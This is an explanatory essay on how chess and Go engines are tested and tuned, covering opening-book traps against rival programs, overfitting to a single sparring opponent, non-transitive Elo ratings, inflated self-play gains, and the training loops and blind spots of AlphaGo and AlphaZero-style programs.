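Necchi later wrote opening books for the program Shredder. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sandro Necchi* gives a 2003 tournament game in which Shredder played 12.Be2, a new move he had helped prepare, against Chess Tiger. Shredder won, but only after 66 moves, so the preparation gave it a playable position rather than an immediate win.

Lines aimed at other programs may be useless or even harmful to someone buying a program. Albert Silver described trying to learn openings from the book of an earlier version, M-Chess Pro 3.5. He followed its variations to the end, usually found one side in a clearly lost position, and gave up because he couldn't expect human opponents to play the same moves. He said this had strongly influenced his decision to buy Genius and Rebel instead.

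Schröder himself had told Noomen to make Rebel 8 avoid M-Chess's lines and to add two or three aimed only at M-Chess 5, as a hint to its makers to stop. In SSDF's tests, Rebel 8 then beat M-Chess 5 by 13.5–6.5 on a Pentium and by 19–1 when M-Chess ran on an older 486 processor. Nobody measured how much those few lines contributed to these results.

### Programs that learn from their losses

Chris Whittington, who wrote Chess System Tal, called for programs to learn to avoid openings they had lost with. When his program played M-Chess with learning turned on for both, it would lose to one of M-Chess's lines, find a way out, and then win five or six games in a row until M-Chess adapted.

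Hyatt's program Crafty had a similar problem with human opponents. It played more than 20,000 games a year on internet chess servers, and Hyatt (1999) describes how opponents looked for a weak line in its opening book, repeated it until they found a win, and then replayed that game many times. Hyatt had been correcting the book by hand, and then programmed Crafty to do it automatically.

According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Book Learning*, Crafty learns in two ways. After a loss, it stops playing the last book move of that game and carries the correction back through several earlier moves so that it leaves the bad line quickly. It also looks at its evaluations for the first ten moves after leaving the book. The line is probably worse than it first appeared if Crafty has won a pawn but the evaluation keeps dropping, and probably better if it has given up a pawn and the evaluation keeps rising.

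In the 1996 dispute, Hyatt warned that a program learning from its results against weak opponents might learn to favor 1.e4, 2.Bc4 and 3.Qf3. These moves set up a crude attack on f7 that beginners often miss and strong players easily stop. He wanted learning to take the opponent's strength into account, and Crafty's code later did this. According to a comment in Debian's *learn.c*, the adjustment depends on the evaluation, the depth of the search behind it, and the rating difference between Crafty and its opponent.

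Learning can also create the lines it is supposed to defend against. Hyatt pointed out that Hirsch could let M-Chess play Rebel for a long time, dropping the lines that lost and keeping those that won. The book would then be full of traps for Rebel, even though nobody had looked for Rebel's mistakes. Hirsch later warned, in a passage quoted by the Chessprogramming Wiki, that making unsuccessful moves less likely narrows a book and may improve results against one opponent while worsening them against others. He preferred M-Chess's method of adding and deleting moves, which he said kept the book varied.

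Learning also could not protect programs that people had already bought without it, such as Genius 3, Hiarcs 3 and Rebel 6, which SSDF went on using as opponents. Moritz Berger also doubted that matches of 20 to 40 games, perhaps spread over several machines, were long enough for learning to help. Hyatt thought ten games might be enough against a program with a narrow opening book.

### New rules for opening books

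Other participants wanted to take the books out of the test. Alexander Fuchs suggested that SSDF turn off the programs' own books and start games from a large, secret set of positions after 7 to 10 moves, playing each position twice with colours reversed. Another poster proposed using about fifty starting positions and replacing them for each round of testing. Herbert Pohlai suggested keeping the books but having the programs replay each game with colours reversed from the position where both had left their books, so that a program that had set a trap would then have to play the losing side.

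The newer rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, adopted much of this approach. They turned learning off and used generic books for all engines. Walker, in *Question to all testers*, asked why testers imposed restrictions that nobody would accept in a tournament for prize money. The CCRL tester Graham Banks answered that they wanted to measure the engine without the influence of its own book or learning, since both gave some engines an advantage. When Leisner, in *CCRL*, asked testers which books they liked, Banks said his limit was 12 moves, or 8 with one particular book.

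These rules stop a developer from choosing the opening, so a stored trap no longer works. However, a neutral test book can still suit some engines better than others.

SSDF kept its approach, and for its May 2023 list it used the engines' own books for Arasan, Wasp and Rebel and a free general book for Leela Chess Zero (SSDF, 2023). Noomen again wrote Rebel's book, and SSDF credited Rebel's rating of 3544 to the combination of the engine and his book. Corbit defends SSDF's approach as a test of the complete product as people buy it. He recommends the SSDF rating to people who want to play online with the complete program, and the CCRL and CEGT ratings to those who, like him, analyse positions with the book turned off.

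## Tuning against a fixed opponent

The winning lines in M-Chess Pro 5's opening book worked mainly against particular versions of its rivals. Ordinary parameter tuning can give an engine a similar advantage without anyone planning it. Suppose a developer picks parameters by their score against one test opponent. One setting makes the engine 10 Elo stronger against everybody. Another gains 10 Elo against the test opponent alone, because that opponent defends its corners badly. Both raise an even score to 51.4%, so the developer can't tell them apart by score. A third setting gains 15 Elo against the test opponent and loses 5 against everyone else. The developer will choose this one because it scores 52.2%.

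### GNU Go as a sparring partner

Computer Go had this problem in the years before DeepMind presented its program AlphaGo in 2016. Most of the stronger programs judged a position by averaging the results of many playouts, which are quick, partly random games played from that position to the end. Many of their developers used GNU Go as an opponent, a free program of an older type that didn't rely on playouts. Huang, Coulom and Lin, in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice*, describe it as the most popular program for comparisons. It was still used this way in 2014, when, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey reported that their neural network beat GNU Go in 86% of games without any search.

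In a July 2008 discussion among GNU Go's developers, one wanted to change the function that estimates which areas each side controls, and proposed testing the new version against the old one. Darren Cook replied that "tuning against just one opponent is risky" and recommended three or four programs with different styles. Yeates (2008), in *How to change the influence function?*, called the problem overfitting and advised using games that were as independent as possible, ideally against people.

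The Go program Mango is a good test of whether this happens in practice. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, a Maastricht University thesis, describes tuning 11 of Mango's parameters against GNU Go on a 9×9 board. The tuner kept a probability distribution for each parameter. In each round, it drew 100 random settings from these distributions, played a batch of games against GNU Go with each setting, and moved the distributions towards the ten settings with the best scores. With batches of 10 games, progress soon stopped because luck decided too much of the top ten. Batches of 500 worked better, but 20 rounds took a million games.

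The tuned Mango then played new games against GNU Go and the old Mango. The Elo gains and 95% margins below are calculated from the scores.

| Opponent | Board | Simulations per move | Tuned Mango's score | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | 9×9 | 3,000 | 65.0%, up from 61.8% | 24 ± 10 |
| Old Mango | 9×9 | 3,000 | 55.4% | 38 ± 7 |
| Old Mango | 9×9 | 200,000 | 57.4% | 52 ± 22 |
| Old Mango | 13×13 | 3,000 | 61.3% | 80 ± 7 |
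| Old Mango | 19×19 | 3,000 | 66.3% | 118 ± 7 |

The gain was smallest against GNU Go, and it carried over to longer searches and to boards the tuner had never used. If the tuner had mostly found ways to exploit GNU Go, the gain should have been largest there. This is good evidence that a million games against one opponent can produce a real improvement. Eleven general search parameters may offer few ways to exploit a particular opponent. The evidence is incomplete, though, because the only other opponent was Mango itself, and gains often look larger in self-play than against unrelated programs.

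Huang and colleagues saw a different pattern when they changed how their program Erica learned the weights that guide its playouts. Erica had learned the old weights from strong players' moves. The new weights made the average playout result agree with Erica's own, more careful evaluation of the same position. On a 9×9 board, the change raised Erica's score from 68.9% to 77.9% (81 ± 35 Elo) against Fuego, another playout-based program, and from 59.3% to 62.6% (24 ± 31 Elo) against GNU Go.

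Huang and colleagues call it a "usual observation" that playout-based programs improve much less against GNU Go than against each other. Their figures only weakly support this. They measured many versions of the weights against Fuego, and the one they used had the best score of its training run. Three later versions from the same run averaged 75.5%, which would reduce the gain against Fuego to about 57 Elo. Erica also had 3,000 playouts per move against Fuego but only 300 against GNU Go, to keep the score near 50%. Huang and colleagues suspect that playout weights matter less in such short searches.

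The new weights, which came from 9×9 positions, clearly failed on the 19×19 board. Erica scored 33.2% against GNU Go with them, compared with 42.0% with the old weights. Board size therefore mattered more than the choice of opponent.

### Ratings on the Computer Go Server

In 2008, Cook also suggested using the Computer Go Server (CGOS), where programs by different developers play each other and receive ratings. A program on CGOS faces many styles of play, so it gains little by exploiting one opponent, but its rating still depends on which other programs are connected.

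In January 2021 Rémi Coulom connected a version of his program Crazy Stone to the Go server CGOS. It used the same neural network and hardware as a version from three years earlier, and he expected the two to be almost equally strong. The old version was rated 4065 and the new one 3618, about 450 points lower, according to the thread *CGOS source on github*, started by Yamashita (2021).

Coulom attributed this to the departure of older playout-based programs from the server, a hypothesis he still wanted to check. Those programs beat GNU Go easily and lost easily to the neural-network programs, so a neural program could raise its rating by beating them. Without them, it had to earn more of its rating directly against GNU Go, and its rating didn't rise as high. Hiroshi Yamashita, who runs the server, suspected that the absence of the program Zen had a similar effect.

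If Elo differences added up, removing the programs in the middle would make ratings less certain but wouldn't push them in one direction. Yamashita had seen the same problem among people. He calculated a rating of 1578 for Ichiyo Shimizu, the strongest woman among professional shogi players, when he counted all her games, but 1286 when he left out her games against other women. Women and men rarely played each other, so the women's ratings relative to the men's depended on few games.

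Yamashita also tried treating the two versions of Crazy Stone as one player. The combined player was rated 3778, but Zen's old rating fell only from 3999 to 3968. Coulom concluded that the Elo model was too inaccurate for these data and had no easy fix.

### Three players and one rating

Elo assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) explains what goes wrong when this isn't true, using an example in which three programs beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Each entry in the table is the row program's chance of beating the column program.

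| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 99% | 1% |
| B | 1% | – | 99% |
| C | 99% | 1% | – |

Elo ratings fit a set of results best when every player's predicted total score equals its actual total. Here each program plays the other two and averages 0.99 + 0.01 = 1 point out of 2. Equal ratings predict ½ + ½ = 1 point, so they fit best. But they also predict an even score in every pairing, although one program in each pairing wins 99% of the games.

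If an exact copy of C joins the pool, A loses to both copies and averages 0.99 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 1.01 points out of 3, while B beats both and averages 1.99. The ratings that fit these totals are no longer equal, even though no player has become stronger or weaker. The figures below come from solving the Elo equations with every pair playing equally often.

| Number of copies of C | A's rating | B's rating | Each C's rating |
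|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −90 | +90 | 0 |
| 10 | −368 | +368 | 0 |

With ten copies, B is rated about 735 points above A, which predicts that B will win nearly 99% of their games, but A still wins 99% of them. If A and B were candidate settings for an engine, a developer who tested them against this pool would choose B.

Real pools contain near-copies too. In the CGOS thread, Brian Lee pointed out that many programs on the server belonged to a few families, and that some of them beat each other in a cycle in sharp openings. In his version of the example, rock gets too high a rating because two scissors players are connected to the server.

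Balduzzi and colleagues also found a cycle among three real Go programs. These were Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using its value network, which estimates who will win, and the other using its policy network, which suggests moves.

| Match | Actual score of the first program | Elo's prediction | Extended rating's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
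| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

A developer using Zen as the only test opponent would have seen the policy version win every game and the value version win 40%. The policy version would have been the obvious choice, even though it lost 70% of its games against the value version. In two of the three matches, the program with the higher Elo rating lost.

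The extended rating in the last column gives each player i two more numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, besides its rating rᵢ:

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ + aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ))

The ratings use a natural logarithmic scale, where 1 unit is about 174 Elo. The new term, aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ, changes sign when the players swap places, and it can be positive for A against B, B against C, and C against A. It considerably improved the fit for eight Go programs, though some improvement was certain because more parameters per player always allow a closer fit. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that extra copies of a player can still distort these ratings.

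Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to deal with copies. The method is based on a contest in which two people each secretly pick a program, and the two programs then play. In the example with A, B and C, the only way to avoid being exploited is to pick each program a third of the time. Nash averaging rates every program by its results against such a mix. When a second C joins, the two copies split C's third evenly, so all the ratings stay equal.

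This solution has drawbacks for someone testing small patches. If one program beats all the others, the mix consists of that program alone, and results against the rest no longer count. Small changes in the results can also change the mix abruptly. No method of averaging can reveal a weakness that none of the programs in the pool exploits.

### Where cycles are common

How much this matters depends on how often cycles occur among the programs that developers test. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the amount of cycling. Very bad players lose to almost everyone and very good ones beat almost everyone, while players in between have many styles that beat one another in circles.

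They tested this on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. For most games, they created about 1,000 players by varying how far ahead a search program looked and changing its random numbers. They also included players that tried to lose. After working out the results of all pairings, they found the players that made up the unexploitable mix, removed them as a group, and repeated this with the remaining players. A large group means many styles at about the same level. The groups were largest at medium strength and shrank towards both ends, though even the top group in 3×3 Go had more than one player.

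Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that full-size Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof uses players that identify themselves to each other by where they put their stones, then win or resign according to a prearranged table. Nobody would write such a program to win games, so the proof is little help in estimating how often cycles affect real testing.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in more than a billion human games from two online chess servers. They sampled games evenly across the months, built a table of results by rating, and measured the size of the groups and the number of three-way cycles. Both were highest at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 and were lower above and below that range. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in over 10,000 games of Chinese chess.

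Most of the chess players also had ratings between 1300 and 1700. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that people get stuck there because learning to beat one style doesn't help against the next. The match between the two peaks fits this idea but doesn't establish it, since the researchers didn't follow players as they tried to improve.

If cycles fade at the top, a single rating should work fairly well for strong chess engines. *Stockfish Family Gauntlet Series* allows a rough check. Stockfish 13 played 40 games against each of 50 engines, and its scores ranged from 34% to 78%. The opponents differed in strength, and their ratings before the event predict a similar range, from 41% to 79%. The actual scores typically differed from the predicted ones by 5.9 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 5.5 in matches of this length. The results give no sign of cycles, although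 40-game matches could easily hide effects of 20 or 30 Elo, which are far larger than the gain from a typical patch.

Results between strong Go programs are less regular. One of the two causes that David Wu, the developer of KataGo, described in the CGOS thread is a complicated opening sequence known as Mi Yuting's flying dagger. Wu estimated that perhaps 30% of the games between certain pairs of programs entered it. One program might then repeatedly fall into the same trap, while a third program avoided the sequence. The Leela Zero versions of the time consistently chose a line that left them worse off.

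The other cause is ladders, in which one side chases a group of stones diagonally across the board and the outcome depends on stones far away. Some neural-network programs judged ladders badly unless they searched a great many positions. Coulom found that a version of Crazy Stone limited to 15 playouts per move had beaten a Leela Zero version twice, both times because of a ladder in the opening. If some programs read ladders well and others don't, the rating gap between A and C can differ greatly from the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C.

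Wu suggested starting test games from positions at about move 20 of many professional games, with each position played from both sides, as chess testers do. This would reduce the effect of a few opening traps, but he didn't expect it to solve the ladder problem. Stockfish's results may also have been so regular partly because its games started from 20 different opening lines, while games on CGOS start from an empty board.

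The fading of cycles in the studies of Czarnecki and Sanjaya is also weaker evidence about tuning than it seems, because most of the players were people or ordinary search programs, not programs tuned to beat a particular opponent. A tuner searches for whatever settings beat the opponent it is given. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning program trained to beat certain opponents may find a very weak strategy that happens to beat them.

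### A varied pool or the previous version

Despite these problems, many chess developers test patches against a single opponent, the engine's own previous version. A poster in the thread started by McDermid called many fast games, typically against the unmodified engine, the best way to tune. The main reason is statistical. Suppose a developer can afford N games, and one game's score has a standard deviation of σ. If the new version plays the old one directly, the standard error of the score is

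σ / √N

With a pool, both versions have to play the same outside opponents, and each gets only half of the games. The developer then subtracts one score from the other, which adds their errors:

√(σ² / (N/2) + σ² / (N/2)) = 2σ / √N

A pool test has twice the error of a direct match when measuring the same gain in Elo, so it needs four times as many games. With half of all games drawn, reaching a margin of error of 2 Elo takes about 58,000 games in a direct match and about 230,000 against a pool, even if every opponent in the pool is equally strong.

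A pool requires even more games when its opponents aren't equal in strength to the engine. A game gives the most information about strength when both sides are equally likely to win. Without draws, the information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the expected score, so an opponent that the engine beats 90% of the time requires about 2.8 times as many games (0.25/0.09) as an equal one. The previous version is always close in strength, and testing against it saves the developer from having to find, install and maintain other people's programs.

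Reusing the old version's results can reduce the number of new games a pool test needs. If the old version has already played far more games against the pool than the new one will, the test needs hardly more new games than a direct match. But every accepted patch creates a new version to compare against, and that version has to play the pool again because its first score was partly luck.

The spinning-top theory is another argument for self-testing. Czarnecki and colleagues show that if a pool includes every style in one of their groups, any player that beats the whole pool must belong to a better group. This could require a huge pool in the middle of the top, but near the tip, where the groups are small, a few opponents may be enough. In a game without cycles, one opponent would be enough. They also simulated simple training in which each new player had to beat the current pool on average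 and then replaced the pool's oldest member. Training with small pools went in cycles, but once the pool was large enough, it reached the strongest player in nearly all the real games.

The case for a pool is that a previous version is still only one opponent, as Cook pointed out to the GNU Go developers. It plays much like the new version, so it rarely exploits the weaknesses they share. In the same discussion, Teo Swee Ann proposed a stricter rule: a new version counts as stronger only if it beats every reference opponent that the old version could beat or draw level with. The rule protects against trading one strength for another, but it may be impossible to satisfy. Under this rule, none of the three programs, the two AlphaGo versions and Zen, would count as stronger than any other.

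A pool of closely related programs has much the same weakness as self-testing. In *Simulating Human Grandmasters*, David, van den Herik and colleagues (2009) improved a chess evaluation by having ten variants compete with each other for 50 generations. They took the variants from separate training runs because the best ten from a single run would have been too similar, a problem they compared to inbreeding. They used an outside program, Crafty, to measure the result. Crafty was as common a benchmark in chess as GNU Go was in Go.

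An engine can also overfit to outside opponents if the same ones are used to judge every patch. A developer can avoid this by using self-play for the many small decisions and a pool of outside opponents to check the total gain occasionally. These checks are practical because the total gain is much larger than the gain from one patch. If a new release is expected to be 40 Elo stronger, a margin of error of 10 Elo is precise enough to confirm most of the gain. With half the games drawn and a pool of roughly equal opponents, reaching that margin takes about 9,300 games.

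## Self-play ratings and the blind spots they hide

A direct match against the previous version is the most efficient way to measure a small gain, but the gain may be smaller against other opponents, an effect called inflation. A worse problem arises when both versions share an error that neither can exploit. Such a blind spot favours neither side, so no number of games between them can reveal it.

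### Why gains look larger in self-play

Two versions of one engine evaluate most positions the same way. If a patch improves how the engine plays rook endings, the two versions still play equally well in everything else, so rook endings decide a large share of their games. Against an unrelated engine, many games are instead decided by differences in how the two engines handle openings, attacks and pawn structures.

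A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each side's performance in a game is its strength plus some luck, depending on how well the game happens to suit its knowledge, and the better performance wins. Each side's luck has a standard deviation of σ, and r is the correlation between the two. If the difference in strength is d, the stronger side wins with probability

Φ( d / (σ × √(2(1 − r))) )

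where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For unrelated engines, r is zero. Close relatives tend to misjudge the same positions in the same way, so r is high and much of the luck cancels out. In the table, d stays at the value that gives a score of 55% against an unrelated opponent.

| Correlation r | Score | Apparent gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 35 |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 49 |
| 0.75 | 59.9% | 70 |
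| 0.9 | 65.4% | 111 |

For small gains, self-play multiplies the Elo difference by about 1/√(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two versions' performances. If r were 0.89, for example, the same improvement would look about three times as large against a close relative as against an unrelated engine.

Inflation can be useful to a developer who only wants to know whether a patch helps, because a larger gap takes fewer games to detect. A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of games needed. The self-play figure becomes misleading when someone presents it as the gain against all opponents.

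Few developers have measured the same change both in self-play and against other engines. The tuned version of Mango gained more against its old version than against GNU Go, the opponent used for tuning, but the difference was barely larger than its margin of error.

*Automatic Tuning & Learning for Slow Chess Blitz Classic* reports that tuning and search improvements together gained more than 300 Elo from version 1.8 to version 2.2. This figure also comes from self-play. The developer expected a smaller gain on rating lists but gave no list ratings to support this.

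A tournament between separately trained players gives a better estimate of playing strength than self-play ratings do. In *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games*, Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2020) trained networks to play small versions of Othello, Connect Four and Gobang. They calculated one rating during training, as each network improved on its predecessors. They calculated another from a tournament for each game, in which the best player from each of 32 training runs and a player that moved at random all played each other. They treated the tournament rating as the real playing strength.

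### How DeepMind tuned AlphaGo

DeepMind relied heavily on self-play to tune AlphaGo before its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) explains that the team first tried changing one parameter at a time. For each value, AlphaGo played 1,000 games against a fixed version of itself at five seconds per move. Each set of games took 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors, so testing five values for each of six parameters would have taken more than eight days.

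The team then switched to Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next. A statistical model estimates the win rate for every combination of values, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The optimizer tries the combination θ with the highest expected improvement:

EI(θ) = E[ max(f(θ) − f*, 0) ]

Here f(θ) is the uncertain win rate and f* is a target, usually the best result so far. Suppose the best result is 60%, and a new combination is equally likely to score 50% or 66%. Its expected improvement is half of 6 points, or 3 points. A combination certain to score 61% has an expected improvement of 1 point, so the optimizer tries the uncertain one first.

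AlphaGo played 50 games with each combination. Each result had a standard error of about 7 percentage points, or 50 Elo, but the model combined information from many trials. At the end, the team chose the combination with the highest estimated win rate.

Tuning the search parameters raised AlphaGo's win rate against its untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one round of development and to 64.4% in another, gains of 94 and 103 Elo. With a tuned formula for dividing up its thinking time, AlphaGo won 66.5% of games against a version that used a fixed 30 seconds per move, a gain of 119 Elo. The paper's abstract gives 66.5% as the result of tuning the latest AlphaGo before the match, but the results section attributes it to the time formula.

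All these figures come from self-play. Chen and colleagues don't report how the tuned and untuned versions compared against people or other programs, or how many games they used to measure the final win rates. Self-play may have inflated the gain from the time formula, which gave AlphaGo the most time around move 150, because AlphaGo's games against itself were usually decided between moves 150 and 200. If games against people are decided earlier, the formula would help less.

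AlphaGo as a whole did play outside opponents. Silver (2016) reports that an earlier version won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. The tuned version then beat Lee Sedol 4–1. These results show that AlphaGo was extremely strong, but the untuned version might have won the same matches, so they don't measure how much of the tuning gain carried over to outside opponents.

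### Handicap stones between versions

In a May 2017 talk, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, described the program's progress in handicap stones, which the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. According to Andy Okun's report of the talk, the version that beat Fan Hui could give four stones to the best earlier programs, such as Zen and Crazy Stone. The version that beat Lee Sedol could give three stones to the Fan Hui version, and the newest version, AlphaGo Master, could give three to the Lee Sedol version.

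Silver warned that these stones may not convert directly into handicaps against people. Professional players suggested that this is because AlphaGo tends to play slowly when ahead, so a version that starts with three extra stones may give its opponent plenty of chances to catch up. A human who defended the same lead more vigorously might need fewer stones.

The conversion to Elo was also uncertain. *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, by pookpooi, gives ratings of about 3700 for the Lee Sedol version and 4800 for Master, read from the chart in the talk. That makes each of the three stones worth 366 Elo. An online Go server used 230 Elo per stone for strong amateurs, which would put Master at about 4400. The stones also weren't worth the same in every comparison. In the earlier four-stone games, according to pookpooi, the stronger side still received 7.5 points as compensation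 for moving second, so the real handicap was closer to three stones.

A poster in *Is AlphaGo already four stones stronger?* suggested that the newer version might have learned to repeatedly exploit the same weakness that Lee Sedol had found in the fourth game of his match. It would then beat the older version by a wide margin without being much better against people. The poster thought it equally possible that the new version was simply much stronger.

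Before its match with Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, Master had played 60 games against leading professionals without a loss. A player with a 95% chance of avoiding defeat in each game would manage this less than 5% of the time, so Master was probably at least 500 Elo stronger than these opponents. But the streak doesn't show how much stronger Master was than the version that played Lee Sedol, since both may have been much stronger than any professional.

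### The AlphaZero training loop

In AlphaGo's successors, self-play provided the training as well as the test. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started from random play and repeated a loop with four steps:

1. The current network, guided by tree search, plays games against itself. Plaat gives 25,000 games per round for AlphaGo Zero.
2. For each position, the program stores the share of the search that went to each move, π, and the final result of the game, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
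3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities p get closer to π and its value estimate v gets closer to z.
4. The new network replaces the old one, and the loop starts again.

Leaving out a term that keeps the network's weights small, training minimises

loss = −Σ π × log p + (v − z)²

The first part, summed over the legal moves, is smallest when p equals π, and the second is smallest when v equals z. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose on its own, so imitating the search improves the network. A better network makes the next search stronger.

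Before step 4, AlphaGo Zero required the new network to win 55% of 400 games against the old one. A network of equal strength would pass this test about 2% of the time, and one 35 Elo stronger would pass about half the time. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the newest network.

Both training targets come from the program itself. If neither the search nor the opponent finds the refutation of a bad move, the program cannot learn from training that the move is bad.

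For example, suppose the network considers a position won for White, although Black has a surprising move that wins. If Black never plays it, White wins every game from there, and training makes the network even more confident. If Black finds the move in a fraction q of the games, the average squared error is

(1 − q) × (v − 1)² + q × (v + 1)²

which is smallest at v = 1 − 2q. If Black finds the move once in a thousand games, the network settles on a value of 0.998 for White, when the correct value is −1.

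The search may also take a very long time to try such a move. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style chess program in which an untried move starts 0.2 below the value of the current position. With an exploration constant of 1.5, a move to which the network gives probability P receives its first visit no earlier than when

1.5 × P × √N > 0.2

where N is the number of visits so far. For a probability of 1%, this takes at least 180 visits, and for 0.1%, about 18,000. Braun's program used only 300 to 600 visits per move during the training run.

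Such programs add random noise to the probabilities so that they explore unlikely moves, but only for the move they are about to play. The noise doesn't help them find a surprising reply three moves later. Even when the search reaches the right move, it will probably abandon it if the network also misjudges the resulting position.

### Why the loop didn't go in circles

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, many researchers expected pure self-play to be unstable. *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* reports Silver's explanation that programs trained this way often beat their predecessor but forget how to beat earlier versions. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem without keeping old versions as training opponents.

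In an online question session, Silver attributed the stability to tree search. Thomas Anthony, who was working on a similar method, explained in more detail in the same discussion. He argued that to exploit a weakness in some position, a player must first learn to steer the game there. The search also explores towards that position, and may find a better defence before the network has learned to aim for it. Without search, the network learns to exploit the weakness immediately, and learns only later that the position was good because the opponent defended badly.

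Anthony also tested other explanations for the stability. AlphaGo Zero replaced only 5% of its stored games in each round, which might have kept it from changing too fast. But Anthony's program remained stable when it discarded all its data every round. It was also stable without added noise and without rotated or reflected copies of positions. These experiments make tree search the most likely explanation, although Anthony's training runs were shorter than DeepMind's.

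AlphaGo Zero's 55% test is a less convincing explanation. Gwern pointed out that a network could gradually lose abilities that the test didn't measure. Playing against the latest version reveals a lost ability only if that version can exploit the loss.

Anthony's argument applies to weaknesses that the search can find. It doesn't cover errors that the search misses, because neither player then has a reason to avoid or aim for positions where they occur. Researchers later trained programs that beat KataGo by exploiting such an error.

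### Fortresses and known problem positions

Chess players have long known that engines misjudge some positions, such as fortresses, in which the weaker side can hold a draw against a much stronger force. For example, a rook protected by a pawn can sometimes hold off a queen by moving back and forth between two safe squares. An evaluation that mostly counts material gives the side with the queen a large advantage, and the search may fail to find a way to make progress but not establish that none exists.

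When two versions of an engine both mistake drawn fortresses for wins by the side that is ahead, both enter them when ahead and fail to seek them when behind. Each version occasionally loses half a point this way, but both do so equally often, so the score stays level. Training is also affected, because games that end in a drawn fortress are useful examples but will be rare if the losing side never looks for one.

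Self-play could in principle reward a patch that fixes the problem, but the gain may be too small to measure in practice. Suppose fortresses matter in one game in a thousand, and the patched engine gains half a point each time. Its average gain is 0.0005 points per game, or about 0.35 Elo. If half of all games are draws, it takes 1.9 million games for the 95% margin of error to shrink to that size. If the patch also slowed the engine by even a fraction of a percent, it could lose more Elo than it gained, although someone analysing a fortress would much prefer the patched version.

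According to its release announcement, Stockfish 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions" and is better at detecting stalemates. The announcement credits several improvements to the search, including correction history, which adjusts the evaluation of a position when the search has repeatedly found the evaluation wrong in similar ones. It gives no figures for fortresses, so it is unclear how many Stockfish still gets wrong.

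The project also trains its networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a different search and a different kind of network. These evaluations can correct errors that only Stockfish makes. But if both engines misjudge a position, training on Leela's evaluations will reinforce Stockfish's error.

DeepMind built a separate test for AlphaGo's known errors. Its researchers told The Verge that they had written a program to search games for positions where AlphaGo seemed to have a particular kind of problem. They tested each new version on these positions as well as in self-play. Such a test can show whether a new version has fixed a known problem, even one that rarely affects its results. It can't reveal an error that nobody has noticed, and a developer who tunes on the positions may run into the same trouble as with the old chess test sets.

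### Three failures in a small AlphaZero

Braun's program shows how self-play training can go wrong. Its final version played 3.25 million complete games against itself during two and a half days of training on one machine with eight graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent. Braun measured its strength against Stockfish 13, which was limited to a fixed number of positions per move. The program reached a rating of 3251 with 100,000 searches per move.

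This outside check also gave inconsistent ratings. With 100 searches per move, the program rated 2328 Elo against one setting of Stockfish and 2456 against a stronger one. With 100,000 searches per move, the two estimates were only 4 Elo apart. Each match had 100 games, and Braun couldn't tell how much of the 128 Elo gap was due to chance, to draws, or to the ratings assigned to the Stockfish settings.

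An earlier version of the program had a blind spot in the endgame. Braun had worried that very long endings would fill the training data with noisy positions, so the program left late positions out of its main training targets and searched them less deeply. It then often failed to convert winning endgames within the maximum game length, and it used the value from a shallow search in place of a result for these unfinished games. The poor values made the network worse at endgames, which led to more unfinished games.

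In the worst period, about one position in seven was excluded from training, and 27 to 32% of games reached the length limit. For 36 to 38% of the stored positions, including some from much earlier in the game, the training target was a value from an unfinished game. The endgame weakness had therefore affected training data for the whole game. Both sides had the same weakness, so neither could learn how to win from the other's play.

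Braun changed the program to run a full search at the point where it cut off a game, and put late positions back into the training data. An earlier comparison had supported using searched values. On 2,282 positions, they predicted the outcome with an average squared error of 0.444, compared with 0.491 for a simple count of material. On a later set of 1,144 positions, the errors were 0.193 and 0.388. The program recovered its ability to win endgames, but Braun had made several other changes at about the same time, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

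Another failure came from TensorRT, the NVIDIA software that prepared the network for fast play. After each block of training, it loaded the new weights into an optimised copy of the network. It reported success, but the copy's predictions no longer matched the original's. On 516 real positions, the KL divergence between their move probabilities averaged about 1.05. This measure is zero when the probabilities are identical, and it fell to 0.0012 after Braun fixed the problem.

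Loading the same weights twice could change a move's raw score by 10 to 15. An increase of 10 in one move's score multiplies its odds against any other move by about 22,000. The fault occurred only with certain optimisation settings, when some internal scaling values started out equal and later diverged.

Self-play is a poor way to find this kind of fault because two sides using damaged copies can still score 50% against each other. The network also trains on these games, which its own predictions did not guide. Braun now compares every copy with its original before using it.

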